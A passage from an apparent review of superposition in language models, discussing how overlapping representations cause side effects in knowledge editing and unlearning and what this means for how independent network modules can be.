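Interference also affects attempts to modify a network. Knowledge editing changes a fact in a language model, such as a person's native language, by adjusting some of its weights. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) analysed a family of editing methods that treat a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The subject of a fact produces an activation vector $k$, called the key, and the matrix returns a value $Wk$.

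Suppose an edit changes the value for key $k_e$ to $v_e$ while disturbing the rest of the table as little as possible. The value for any other key $k_j$ then shifts by

$$p\,(v_e-Wk_e),\qquad p=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys already in the table. The other fact is unaffected only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening, a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction. For example, if $C$ is the identity, $k_e=(1,0)$ and $k_j=(0.6,0.8)$, then $p=0.6$, so the second fact receives 60% of the change made to the first.

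Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap $p$ for pairs among 128 facts in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had exceptions. Larger models had a larger share of values near zero. One of the strongest overlaps, above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, was between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit that changed one man's native language to French also changed the other's to French.

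Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The two Vladimirs share a first name and have similar surnames, and another strongly overlapping pair, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", ends in the same characters. At the first layer, the model has done little to combine tokens into meanings, so these overlaps may reflect similar spelling. A layer can also give two facts similar keys without storing more features than it has dimensions.

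The formula for the side effects holds whatever causes the overlap, and the side effects of successive edits add up as interference does. Suppose each edit shifts some other fact's value by 1% of its size. Five edits would typically shift it by about 2% if the shifts are independent, or by 5% if they are all in the same direction. After 1,000 edits, the totals would be 32% and 1,000%.

Overlap between facts would explain why short and long series of edits give such different results. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that 1,000 edits lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The second study used AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge.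 A failure this general may also have other causes.

AlphaEdit allows only changes to the weights that have no effect on a set of protected keys. If those keys span the whole space, no such change exists, so a layer that uses all its dimensions can protect them only approximately. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points to another source of error, the need to estimate the protected directions from a sample of keys. The remaining side effects accumulate from edit to edit and may not cancel. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that, in a model that handles both images and text, later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. A long series of edits may therefore behave more like the worst case than the typical one.

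### Removing knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap predicts the side effects of unlearning, using two models, two unlearning methods and three subject areas. Answers about people, medical terms and other entities were scored from 0 to 1. When the removed entities overlapped strongly with an untouched group, that group's score fell by 0.331 on average, while the score for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the untouched group's score by only 0.052.

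Strong overlap meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in some layer after whitening. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that similar, so this damage comes from a few nearly identical representations rather than the sum of many small overlaps. Some of the overlapping entities may be related in meaning. The random removals may also have removed less knowledge, since the researchers matched only the number of entities.

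Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model rather than what to remove from it. They trained six language models on Wikipedia and let biology articles update only a small reserved set of attention heads and neurons while a restriction was in place. Across the models, the restriction covered anywhere from none to all of training. The longer it lasted, the further apart the models' representations of biology and other subjects became.

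The researchers then used three unlearning methods to remove knowledge of biology. For the same loss of biology, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the margins of error overlapped. This is good evidence that a model's internal organisation affects how cleanly people can modify it, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. It is less direct evidence about superposition, because the training also concentrated biology in particular weights and the researchers did not measure overlap between individual features.

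How much damage each fact suffers also depends on the removal method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared two unlearning methods on sets of connected facts. Before unlearning, models recalled the most connected facts best. A method based on gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely, reversed this pattern, so the most connected facts became the least likely to survive. The other method weakened the pattern but did not reverse it. The researchers meant to remove all of these facts, so the result concerns where damage concentrates, not how far it spreads.

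### Which kinds of independence survive

Modules can do separate jobs on typical inputs despite superposition, provided few enough features are present at once. With random directions and equal strengths, a typical error of 0.1 allows one other feature for every 100 dimensions, or about 41 in Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. If 300 features were present, close to the number of active latents per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, the typical error would be 0.27. A language model with that many features present would need better-than-random directions for features that occur together, weak strengths for most of the features, or computations that tolerate fairly large errors.

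Modules can still be modified independently, but only within limits. A few changes to one module may do little harm to the others, unless the modules' representations are nearly the same. Many changes can together do serious damage, even if each has only a small side effect. A successful double dissociation shows that one removal was selective, but not that a hundred such removals would be. Li and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can estimate some of the risk in advance by measuring overlap.

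Modules whose features overlap are not isolated in the worst case. Small effects that normally cancel can add up under inputs or changes chosen to make them do so, as may have happened in the adversarial tests of parameter decomposition. Linear readouts are strictly isolated only when they use perpendicular subspaces, which are limited in number. A network could still isolate a few important modules and let everything else overlap, but each dimension reserved for them would leave one fewer for the remaining features, which would then interfere with one another more.
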